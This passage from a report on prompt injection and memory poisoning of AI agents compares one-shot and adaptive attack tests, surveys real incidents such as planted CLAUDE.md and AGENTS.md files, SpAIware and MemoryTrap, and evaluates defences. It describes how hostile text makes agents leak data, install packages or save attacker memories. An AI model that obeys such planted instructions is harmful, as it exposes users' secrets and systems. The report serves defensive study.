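| Adds protective text to the prompt | Spotlighting, over 95%; Prompt Sandwiching, over 95%; RPO, 96–98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, over 90% each; PIGuard, 71% |
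| Runs a test that the attacker can't see | Data Sentinel, beaten in every case; MELON, 76–95% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. These results barely predicted how the defences would perform against an attacker who searches for attacks that work. Nasr and colleagues think one reason is that many defences learn from a small collection of known attacks, so a good score on similar attacks mostly shows that they have learned those attacks.

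Tests of MELON roughly separate the effect of knowing a defence from the effect of searching for attacks against it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. An automated search given no information about MELON beat it 76% of the time, by finding texts that happened to work only in the first run. Given a full description of the defence, the search wrote texts designed to work only in the first run, and succeeded 95% of the time. Search alone therefore accounted for most of the attack's success, and the description added 19 percentage points.

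These rates are not forecasts of what a criminal would achieve. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. One method gave the attacker 160 tries per case, in 32 sessions of five. Against the detectors, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which makes it much easier to search for an attack that works. The stranger in the invoice example doesn't get that score.

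They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. On a selected subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together beat every challenge. Their 100% success rate reflects both human ingenuity and an enormous number of attempts, so it doesn't show how often one skilled person would succeed.

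Automated attackers have improved since then. According to Help Net Security, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios it hadn't trained on and succeeded in 84% of them, while people had succeeded in only a small share. It also practised against a simulation of an office vending machine run by an AI agent, then attacked the real machine and achieved all three attack goals, including cutting the price of an item to $0.50. A test that uses only texts from 2024 therefore becomes less informative as attackers get better tools.

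### How large is the gap on average?

A later comparison, separate from *PIPETTE*, seems to measure how much fixed tests miss. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences and an undefended model on AgentDojo, using two small open models. For each defence, they compared the most successful of several fixed attacks with the most successful of six adaptive ones. With Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was 11.5 percentage points higher for the adaptive attacks.

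The two rates cover different cases, however. The fixed attacks ran on all 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have cost too much. He and colleagues chose those 40 because the undefended model had already failed on them against at least one fixed attack from another set.

That choice alone could produce much of the gap. If, for illustration, half of the 420 cases were vulnerable in this sense and all the successful fixed attacks fell in that half, the same attacks would have scored 43% on the vulnerable cases without any adaptation. The paper doesn't report how the fixed attacks did on the 40 cases, which would have settled the question.

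Case selection is a less convincing explanation for the defences that looked best in the fixed test. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had low attack success rates there, but the adaptive rates in this group reached 50%. An easy set of cases can't add many successes if the fixed attacks hardly ever worked on any case. It is therefore credible that adaptive attacks succeed more often, especially given the work by Nasr and colleagues, but doubling a fixed-test rate doesn't reliably predict the adaptive rate.

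Adaptive attacks don't always succeed. RETA, the defence that He and colleagues propose, uses varied attacks generated by another model to train an agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request. It kept the success rate of all six adaptive attacks below 10% on the 40 cases for both models. The result is more convincing because the training attacks came from different task suites than the test cases, though an attacker with more resources might still find attacks that these six searches missed.

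### Single messages and conversations

An attacker who talks to a model can also adapt within a conversation. Cisco, a network and security company, tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single messages and about 1,450 conversations. These were mostly jailbreaks, with tactics such as role play and rewording a refused request, so they say more about a malicious user than about the author of a hostile email. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates in percent:

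| Model | Single message | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1 | 88.3 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |

Single-message tests can't reliably tell a buyer which model is safest, because they don't understate every model's risk by the same factor. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 against single messages but clearly worse in conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded relatively often with single messages but only about 8% of the time in conversations, the lowest rate of all 15 models.

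All three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than in one-shot tests. ASR@k can't fall as $k$ grows if the attacks stay the same, so something else must have differed. Cisco's conversations may have used other requests, or the earlier turns may have made the models more likely to refuse. Either way, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra attempts. A model's settings can also affect the attack success rate more than the choice between the two tests does. When Cisco switched on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, the attack success rate in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5%.

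### Harm after the tested session

Repeating an attack, or adapting it within a session, doesn't measure what a planted memory does afterwards. MemoryDojo measures both the immediate and the later effect, so it shows how well the first predicts the second. Each cell in the table gives three percentages from the single-domain tests by Yang and colleagues: the usual ASR in the session where the agent read the text, then task-level reach and behavioural reach.

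| Memory system | Simple text | Refined text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 25.3 / 21.0 / 45.7 | 19.4 / 44.0 / 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 23.1 / 7.8 / 24.7 | 4.3 / 9.3 / 30.1 |
| Letta | 24.2 / 15.3 / 16.7 | 25.8 / 46.3 / 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 21.0 / 7.9 / 14.5 | 9.7 / 21.0 / 39.8 |
| Memora | 23.1 / 20.4 / 38.7 | 24.7 / 29.8 / 66.7 |

With Graphiti, the refined text would have looked nearly harmless in a one-shot test, at 4.3%, but it affected a later session in 30.1% of runs. With Letta, the simple text had an effect more often immediately (24.2%) than later (16.7%), and Mem0 shows the same pattern. In both systems, the agent often obeyed the text when it first read it but never did so again.

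The share of runs with a later effect has an advantage over the immediate rate because it counts any success across an average of 7.6 later sessions. Comparing single sessions is fairer. On that measure, the simple text was more effective immediately and the refined text was more effective later in all five memory systems. A one-shot test is therefore most misleading about refined texts, which are the kind an attacker targeting memory would try to write.

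Even for Letta, the immediate rate doesn't overstate the total risk, though it can overstate how often the harm comes back. A run in which the agent obeys at once has already failed, and later failures can only add to the number of affected runs. With the simple text, between 24.2% and 40.9% of Letta runs failed at some point. The lower figure assumes that every run with a later failure had also failed at first, and the higher figure assumes that none had.

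After the long history of harmless conversations, the immediate rate is an even less reliable guide to later risk. With Memora, the immediate rate was 20.2%, the task-level reach was 5.3% and the behavioural reach was 45.2%. A one-shot test would overstate the danger of any particular later session by a factor of about four and understate the danger over the whole run by more than half. With Letta, the rate was 10.5% immediately and zero afterwards.

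In the invoice example, a one-shot test would record a success for the defence if the assistant had no invoice to send on the day it read the email.

### What one-shot tests are good for

One-shot tests take little compute. In Security Arena, the 945 battles lasted 13,189 rounds, which needed about 26,000 model calls and, by Jain and colleagues' estimate, about 110 million tokens. Stopping each battle after the first round would have taken 1,890 calls, about one-fourteenth as many. Following a planted memory also adds sessions. MemoryDojo's single-domain tests run 802, where a one-shot test would need 93. A developer who wants to check every small change to an agent can't practically run an adaptive search each time.

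One-shot tests are also easier to repeat. Two laboratories can run the same 420 AgentDojo cases and compare the results, whereas an adaptive test depends on the attacker model, its instructions and sometimes luck. A failed search, such as PISmith's against RAISED, is also hard to interpret. Nasr and colleagues warn that their results are not a ranking of the 12 defences, because they chose different benchmarks and attacks for each. But repeatable tests are less useful for comparison when scores are close to zero. After one round of Security Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both had a perfect record, so the test couldn't separate them.

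Many attackers aren't persistent. Someone who sends the same hostile email to thousands of firms may never check why it failed at one of them. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attacks, and a fixed test measures that value reasonably well.

A rate after 200 attempts also assumes that the operator ignores 199 failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the operator notices and blocks the attacker after any failed attempt with probability $d$. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

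$$\frac{p}{1 - (1-p)(1-d)}$$

because each further attempt requires that the last one neither succeeded nor led to a block. If $p$ is 1% and $d$ is 10%, the attacker succeeds 9.2% of the time, however many attempts they planned. Without blocking, 200 independent attempts would succeed 87% of the time. For an assistant whose operator watches it closely, a rate after a few attempts may be more realistic than ASR@200.

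This argument is much weaker when the attacker practises on a copy that the operator can't see. The attacker might make 500 attempts on the copy and only one on the live system. A test that allowed one attempt, with text already refined on a copy, would represent this case better than a test that used a fixed text or allowed 500 attempts on the live system.

One-shot tests are also better evidence of danger than of safety. A high success rate is enough to show that the agent is unsafe, so the developer can start repairs without running a more elaborate test. A low rate shows only that those particular texts didn't work on the first try, in the session where the agent read them.

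### Designing a test that lasts longer

A longitudinal test follows the same agent over several attempts and sessions. Its result means little unless the researchers say what the attacker and the agent could do and remember. They can report it as $Q(k, T)$, the share of targets on which the attacker's goal is met at least once, given up to $k$ attempts and $T$ further sessions of ordinary work after the last attempt. A one-shot test measures $Q(1, 0)$. Comparing it with $Q(15, 0)$ for an attacker who can't see earlier results shows the effect of repetition. Repeating the 15-attempt test with an attacker who can see them shows the effect of adaptation. Raising $T$ from 0 to 10 or 60 shows how often the goal is first met in later sessions.

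A test that counts *attempts* needs to define an attempt, which might be one email, one conversation or a whole search on a private copy. Private attempts should have their own budget. Testers should also report whether the test stops at the first success and whether a failed attempt can get the attacker blocked.

A test should give the attacker only the feedback a real attacker would have. Someone who attacks by email would not normally see the agent's reasoning or a detector's score, so a test that reveals them measures a different threat. In the invoice test, the attacker would learn only whether an invoice arrived, and perhaps how long it took.

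What each side has in memory can affect the result more than the choice of model does. Jain and colleagues ran Claude Opus as the attacker against three defenders in three scenarios. It won 57.4% of battles when the defender started fresh each round and 31.5% when the defender remembered earlier rounds. Its win rate fell further, to 14.8%, when its instructions also took the defender's memory into account. Researchers should report what the attacker remembers, what is in the agent's memory at the start and whether the agent remembers failed attacks. An assistant with an empty memory is an unusual target, and the results for Letta show how much a realistic history can matter.

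The effect of the *number of sessions* also depends on the kind of work. A false invoice preference has ten chances to take effect in ten billing requests, but may have none in ten restaurant bookings. Results should include both the rate per session and the share of runs with any failure, since neither can substitute for the other. Researchers also need to set the scoring rule before they start. In the same 945 battles, Jain and colleagues found 108 wins when they counted protected text only where it clearly broke the rules, and 152 when they counted it anywhere in the defender's output.

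Descriptions of a test can easily leave out resets. If the researchers restore the agent's memory after each attempt, they measure separate attacks on identical copies of the agent. If they don't, a failed email may still leave part of a split attack in memory, or make the agent more likely to reject the next one. The researchers also need to account for the mailbox, the calendar and the model itself. The stranger's email might remain in the inbox after the memory has been wiped, where the agent could read it again, and a provider might update the model halfway through a test that runs for weeks.

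## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Researchers set up all the tests described so far. The strongest evidence from ordinary use comes from Microsoft (2026), which reported in February that companies were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in the memories of AI assistants.

### Companies that plant their own recommendations

The method uses a website button labelled "Summarize with AI", a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This is an attempted explicit write, and because it arrives as the user's own message, the assistant has little basis for treating it as third-party text.

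Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, spread across more than a dozen industries, including finance and health, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools, including a ready-made package that adds such buttons to a website.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether any recommendation changed. Using a made-up website, it showed that one click could put an entry in an assistant's memory. But it found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer worked on its own Copilot. The post also includes an invented story about a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because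 of a planted memory.

The count of 50 prompts probably understates how often companies use the tactic, because Microsoft counted links in email and the buttons sit on web pages. Microsoft doesn't say how many links it reviewed, so readers can't calculate a rate from the count. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), gives an inflated figure of over 50 companies, apparently by confusing the prompts with the businesses behind them.

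### Hostile files for coding agents

Criminals have also tried to make hostile instructions outlast a session, mostly by planting files that coding agents read. The Hacker News (2026) describes TrapDoor, a campaign that the software security firm Socket analysed in May 2026. The attackers published more than 34 malicious packages in three public code libraries to steal passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Some of the packages also plant hidden instructions in CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, where developers leave standing instructions for Claude Code and the code editor Cursor. An agent that follows the hidden instructions runs a "security scan" that collects secrets and sends them out.

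The malware directly edits these instruction files, which are separate from the notes an agent writes for itself, so it doesn't have to get a model to save anything. TrapDoor is good evidence that criminals want lasting control over agents, but no evidence of how often real agents save hostile text themselves.

The attackers also proposed adding such files to well-known AI projects, including LangChain and Browser Use. If a project accepted the change, the instructions could reach other developers who work on its code. Socket thinks the attackers were probably testing whether they could insert instructions into projects this way.

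A newer case has the same limitation. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the company Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. The file, another kind of standing instruction file, told OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped it. Nobody knows how the file got there, though a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking the user.

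When Forever's researchers opened Codex in that folder, it followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts. That figure assumes that the user has already told Codex to trust the folder, and the researchers usually replaced the malware with a harmless program. Codex first changed its own computer-wide settings, so every later session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. The only evidence from real use is one blocked attempt.

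Forever also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, which redirected the agent's requests to a server the researchers controlled about half the time. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the researchers say the companies have nothing to patch, because the agents are meant to follow these files.

Skills shared online come closer to memory poisoning in the strict sense. VirusTotal (2026), a service that scans files for malware, lists memory implants among the techniques it found in skills for OpenClaw. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public OpenClaw skills, identified 49 (about 2%) as probably malicious. One of these puts attacker-controlled content in the agent's memory. Both findings show that someone published such skills, but not that the skills harmed anyone.

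Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers an analysis by the vendor Ox Security of components from July to October 2026. Of the agent skills that Ox had already flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool's description). This figure doesn't show how common memory attacks are, because it excludes skills that Ox hadn't flagged and most prompt injections don't target memory.

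### Demonstrations on real products

Researchers have planted memories in several widely used products, usually on their own accounts or computers. These demonstrations show that an attack was possible on a particular version of a product, but not how often it would succeed against other people.

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack that security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed in September 2024. Text from an untrusted source got ChatGPT to save a hostile memory. From then on, the macOS app sent the attacker everything the user typed and every reply, including in new conversations. According to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024), OpenAI had extended the memory feature to free and most paying users only that month.

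According to TechSpot, OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report because it considered the problem a safety issue, not a security one. It issued a fix after he built a working attack. The fix blocked the route by which data left the app, according to a statement quoted by Futurism. It left the write stage unchanged, so untrusted text could still create memories.

Later demonstrations used planted memories to trigger other actions. In *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, a file that the user shares with ChatGPT causes it to save the attacker's instructions to its memory. ChatGPT then carries out the attacker's task before it answers each question, which Radware used to leak data. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that researchers have also demonstrated memory poisoning on Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

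Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) demonstrates a compaction-driven write. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel chatbot with Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service that adds a summary of each session to the agent's instructions in later sessions. The researchers had a user ask the chatbot to read a web page containing hidden text that imitated the format of the summarising model's instructions. The chatbot gave a normal answer about national parks, but the session summary now contained the attacker's instructions. In later sessions, the chatbot secretly sent the user's conversation history to an outside server.

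Unit 42 used Amazon's default summarising prompt but left Bedrock Guardrails, an optional protection, switched off. Unit 42 doesn't consider the result a vulnerability in Bedrock, and Amazon says that Guardrails with the right policy protects against such attacks. The result therefore applies to developers who enable memory without Guardrails. The chatbot was Unit 42's own and had no customers who needed a fix.

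Cisco attacked Claude Code's memory with a different method, later named MemoryTrap. The user asks Claude Code to set up a downloaded project and approves installing its packages. One package runs a script that overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer and changes the global settings. The script also turns automatic memory back on each time the user starts Claude Code. In Cisco's test, the poisoned agent recommended storing a secret key directly in shared source code and gave no warning.

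An attacker who can run the script can already execute code on the victim's computer and could steal the key directly. Changing the memory mainly helps the attack persist and disguises it, since the bad advice appears to come from an assistant the developer trusts. As with TrapDoor, a script edits the files without involving the model, so the attack skips the write stage.

Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code by removing user memories from the system prompt, so that they carry less authority. It also told Cisco that it considers the user and any script running as the user fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. The change therefore weakens the effect of a poisoned memory file but doesn't stop a script from writing one.

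In Help Net Security's April 2026 interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler warns that one poisoned memory could spread between users and agents. In Cisco's published test, the attack persisted across projects on one computer. Cisco considers spread to colleagues possible but did not observe it. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* also presents MemoryTrap as an important case, but its author worked on the Cisco research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

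### A travel assistant that exists only in a script

Forcepoint, another security vendor, drew wide attention in August 2026 with a story about a travel assistant. The assistant reads a web page about flight disruption whose hidden text names a fake company as the official emergency booking provider. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake company.

This didn't happen to a customer or a real assistant. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* presents the case as a concept and illustrates it with a short Python program that contains no language model. The program searches the page for phrases written to match the attacker's text, saves what it finds and later inserts it into a prepared answer. The "vulnerable agent" is programmed to repeat the false advice, so running the program can't show whether a real model would. Faizan says the example is "not a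 full-fledged attack scenario", but Forcepoint's promotional page for the same research uses the heading "Working Exploits, Not Theory".

The story is still plausible. Torres and colleagues, for instance, got real models to act on false contact details in email. But the story adds no evidence of its own, so a count of "known cases" shouldn't include it.

### Did any of these attackers adapt?

In most of these cases, the attacker plants something once. Microsoft found many similar prompts but doesn't report that any company rewrote one after an assistant ignored it. Unit 42's web page and Cisco's package each deliver one fixed set of instructions, and the agent's own memory or settings then keep the attack going.

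TrapDoor's operators had more opportunity to adapt. They released packages in waves, and the Python packages fetched their main program from a website the operators controlled, so they could change the program's behaviour without publishing anything new. By submitting proposals to AI projects, they could also learn which changes maintainers accept. However, this feedback comes from people and ordinary malware. Socket's findings, as The Hacker News reports them, don't include an attacker who studied an agent's response and then rewrote the instructions.

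The AGENTS.md file is harder to judge, because a finished file doesn't show how many earlier versions failed. It runs to 13 KB of dull engineering guidelines, and Forever reports that Codex refuses a short request to install a package. Whoever wrote it may have learned this by testing drafts on a private copy of Codex, or may just have wanted the file to look ordinary.

Rehberger gives the clearest example of an attacker changing course after planting a memory. In *AI Domination*, his 2025 follow-up to SpAIware on Embrace The Red, the compromised ChatGPT takes new commands from a server he controls. He used the server to plant several false memories about the user and then to have ChatGPT generate a picture based on them. An attacker with this access would need to succeed only once at planting a memory and could then choose a new goal every day. If the agent also sends data back, the attacker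 can see what each command did, which completes the attacker-side loop.

Rehberger was attacking his own test account. His work also shows adaptation over a longer period, because after OpenAI closed one way of getting data out, he looked for another. Criminals can do the same, and they can start from published research.

### What a lack of reports can tell us

O'Flaherty reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT services company Conscia, told her that most demonstrations had come from researchers and that this gave firms time to prepare.

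This fits the public record if "attackers" means criminals who poison an agent's learned memory. It doesn't conflict with Microsoft's findings, because the companies in those cases were advertising to people, not breaking into their systems. Kasabji's job gives him a better view of current attacks than most people. But he can only know about attacks that someone has detected, and this kind might go undetected for several reasons.

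One is delay. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes an experiment in which researchers attacked 80 agents in simulated worlds over 16 days. In one case, agents revisited a malicious address from memory about 46 hours later. Real delays can be much longer, since Bedrock can keep memories for up to 365 days. The searches that Microsoft suggests to security teams cover at most 30 days of data. If a link plants a false auditor's address in February and the assistant first uses it at the end of the year, those searches won't find the link.

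Microsoft's searches also look for suspicious links and clicks, so a firm could find every such click and still not know whether any assistant's memory had changed. Users can usually read their assistant's saved memories in its settings, but few would have a reason to. Without a record of where an entry came from, even someone who finds a false one may take it for the model's own mistake.

Reports also depend on where security companies look. They scan email links, public code libraries and shared skills. The real attempts described above turned up in places like these or on a computer running a vendor's software. Nobody scans the private memories of thousands of firms' assistants in the same way.

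A rough calculation shows how little silence rules out. Suppose victims notice one successful attack in five, trace one in five of those to the agent's memory, and make one in four of those public. These numbers are invented, but together they mean that 1% of successful attacks lead to a public report. If $N$ attacks succeed independently, the chance that nobody reports any of them is

$$0.99^N$$

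With 100 successful attacks, the chance that none is reported is 37%. That chance falls to 5% at about 300 successful attacks. If better records raised the share of attacks that lead to a report to 10%, it would fall to 5% at 29.

The share of attacks that victims notice surely varies with the harm. A firm that pays a fake supplier will probably notice the missing money and investigate, so the lack of public cases is moderately good evidence that criminals aren't using planted memories for large-scale payment fraud. It is much weaker evidence that attackers aren't making assistants copy invoices to a stranger or recommend a slightly worse product, since the victim may never find out.

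## Which protections for agent memory work, and at what cost?

The victim may never notice a planted memory, so an agent needs protections that work without anyone spotting the attack. They can act when the agent writes to memory, when the system retrieves an entry or when the agent uses a tool. An attack has to get through all three stages, so if a protection at each stage halved its chances and the three failed independently, its success rate would fall to an eighth of what it was. But two filters that look for the same signs will usually miss the same text.

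### Why injection detectors miss ordinary facts

A detector for prompt injection looks for text that gives the model orders. It would probably catch an email telling the invoice assistant to remember a forwarding rule. But if the email only states that copies of the firm's invoices go to a certain address, it contains no order to find. The statement is harmful because it is false, and its wording doesn't show that, since a real bookkeeper could send the same sentence.

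Dash and colleagues ran four detectors on MPBench. They call an attack strong-signal if its text contains a recognisable pattern, such as a command or heavy repetition, and weak-signal if it reads like ordinary content. The table gives the percentage of texts each detector flagged. The last three rows show versions the researchers retrained or adapted for memory poisoning.

| Detector | All hostile texts | Strong-signal | Weak-signal | Harmless texts |
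| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 38.3 | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| DataFilter | 23.0 | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |
| CommandSans | 52.3 | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| PromptArmor | 67.7 | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 5.3 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0 | 72.8 | 43.3 | 8.7 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6 | 74.5 | 42.3 | 2.7 |

After retraining, PIGuard caught far more weak-signal attacks and CommandSans raised far fewer false alarms, so Dash and colleagues understate the gains for these two detectors when they conclude that retraining brings no meaningful improvement. But every version still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks, even though these texts weren't written to evade any of the detectors.

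Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap with their GhostWriter emails. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for injections, caught 85% of the emails that contained orders but only 6% of those that contained politely worded false claims. DataFilter caught none of the emails.

False alarms are the main drawback of a detector. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 texts an assistant reads are hostile. At its MPBench rates, PromptArmor would catch 68 of them and flag about 1,000 harmless texts. A firm could perhaps accept keeping 1% of harmless text out of memory, but an employee who reviewed every alarm would read about 15 harmless texts for each hostile one.

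### Warnings in the system prompt

A developer can also tell the model what not to save. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four such defences. The first is a plain warning not to form memories when outside content asks for them. The second is an optimised warning, which an automated method called GEPA repeatedly rewrote to resist attacks. The third puts outside content between special markers and tells the model to form no memories from it. The fourth combines the markers with the plain warning.

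The researchers then repeated their automated search for attack text as an adaptive attacker who knew the format of the defended prompt. The table gives the percentage of attacks on conversation goals that produced a memory write. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the original attack and the second for the adaptive one.

| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Marking | Marking and plain warning |
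| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
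| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

The optimised warning let through 64.6% of adaptive attacks on Kimi and 25.2% on DeepSeek (the paper's text gives 21.8%), although it appears to stop the original attack almost completely. For action goals, the share of attacks on Kimi that got through rose from 2.5% with the original attack to 37.5% with the adaptive one.

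The adaptive attack did worse than the original in 7 of the 24 combinations of model and defence. A real attacker could use the original text in those cases, so the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of the risk for each combination. By that measure, a developer who chose the best of the four defences for each model would let through at most 3.4% of these attacks on five of the models, and 25.2% on DeepSeek. No single defence prompt achieves these rates on all six models, so a developer who changes models would have to test again.

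With either warning in place, every model still reliably remembered things when a user directly asked it to. That check doesn't cover useful facts in documents and emails, which a strict rule is likely to keep out of memory. For example, under the marking defence, the invoice assistant shouldn't save a client's new address from an email even if the change is genuine.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried scanning each document before the assistant reads it. Their best scanner, based on the open model Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the hostile passage, which the system can then remove. But every passage in these attacks includes instructions meant to make the assistant save something. The MPBench results suggest that a scanner would have more trouble with a false statement that contains no instructions.

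### Scoring each proposed memory

AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues built against GhostWriter, checks a proposed memory instead of the incoming message. In its middle setting, an LLM gives the entry four scores between 0 and 1. These are its usefulness for future tasks ($u$), the reliability of the information ($r$), its type ($t$) and its origin ($o$). The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for the user, 0.8 for an internal email, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted sender. An ordinary program then calculates

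$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o)$$

and saves the entry only if its overall usefulness $U$ is above 0.4 and its vulnerability $V$ is below 0.6.

If the LLM classifies the stranger's invoice rule as an instruction, $V$ is $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$ and the program rejects it. If it classifies the same rule as a workflow, $V$ is 0.56 and the rule passes, provided it also looks essential to future work. As a preference, the rule scores 0.40, and a false change of address scores 0.08. An attacker who knew the formula would only need to word the rule so that it doesn't read as an instruction. Source labels also do little against a hijacked colleague's account, because an instruction in an internal email scores only 0.2.

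This probably explains why the middle setting let in at least 70% of the polite GhostWriter entries with Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. The strictest setting worked much better. It uses a seven-item checklist and rejects outright any entry that could harmfully change the agent's behaviour. A second LLM then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. This setting let in an average of 15% of hostile entries with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled to apply the checklist.

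AM-Sentry can also screen memories at retrieval, using another LLM call to drop entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain orders or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With this screen and the strictest setting, the full attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on the three larger models and 20% of the time on Llama.

The screen clearly helped Llama, but its effect on the other models is uncertain. If 15% of hostile entries get in and the agent acts on about 60% of them, as it did on average without a defence, the attack would succeed about 9% of the time even without the screen.

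AM-Sentry reduced the agents' usefulness only slightly in a simulated working week. With the A-Mem memory system, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models under the stricter configurations, and tool use stayed about as accurate as before. Llama's performance fell more because it rejected many legitimate memories. Deadlines and contact details changed during the week, so the agents had to update their stored information. But Torres and colleagues chose the formula's weights by intuition and tested only attackers who were unaware of the defence.

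### Asking the user and holding entries back

AM-Sentry never consults the user, who often knows whether an entry is true. If the invoice assistant asks whether its user wants copies sent to an unfamiliar address, the user can reject the false preference at once. Asking for confirmation therefore blocks the write stage most reliably when the entry describes the user's own wishes, and less reliably when it states facts about other people. A user asked to confirm a colleague's new address may accept it, because checking would mean contacting the colleague.

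Asking users to approve memory entries interrupts them, and an assistant that requests approval for 20 entries a day trains its user to approve them without reading. It could ask only about entries that come from outside sources and affect where money or documents go, and show the original sentence and sender with each one. An attacker who knew of this rule would probably split the content into parts that don't need approval.

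A *quarantine* keeps a doubtful entry in a separate store until a second source confirms it. The agent doesn't use this store for ordinary work, so it has to do without any useful information in the entry while it waits. The second source has to be independent, or a stranger who planted the entry by email could confirm it with another email. Dash and colleagues recommend recording the origin of every entry so that a system can quarantine or demote the untrusted ones, but they didn't test this.

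They also recommend saving less to memory. OpenClaw's cautious policy let in about half as many of their attacks as Hermes's did, although the two agents also differ in other ways. Under a narrow policy, every user's agent forgets more of what that user would have wanted it to keep. The broadness check for learned rules involves a similar trade-off when it narrows a rule before saving it.

### Limiting which memories return

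Giving each user a separate memory store keeps one employee's false entry from reaching the rest of the firm. But colleagues then cannot benefit from each other's corrections, and firms often share memory to get that benefit. An attacker can still poison one person's store or get hostile text into documents that people exchange.

Separating memories by task is less useful against a well-aimed attack. Agents in MemoryDojo carried out the attacker's goal mostly in the domain it belonged to, where a barrier between tasks wouldn't stop them. A barrier would reduce a smaller risk by keeping planted memories out of unrelated tasks. In the experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, a model that chose which memories to load returned planted action memories for 13–18% of unrelated tasks.

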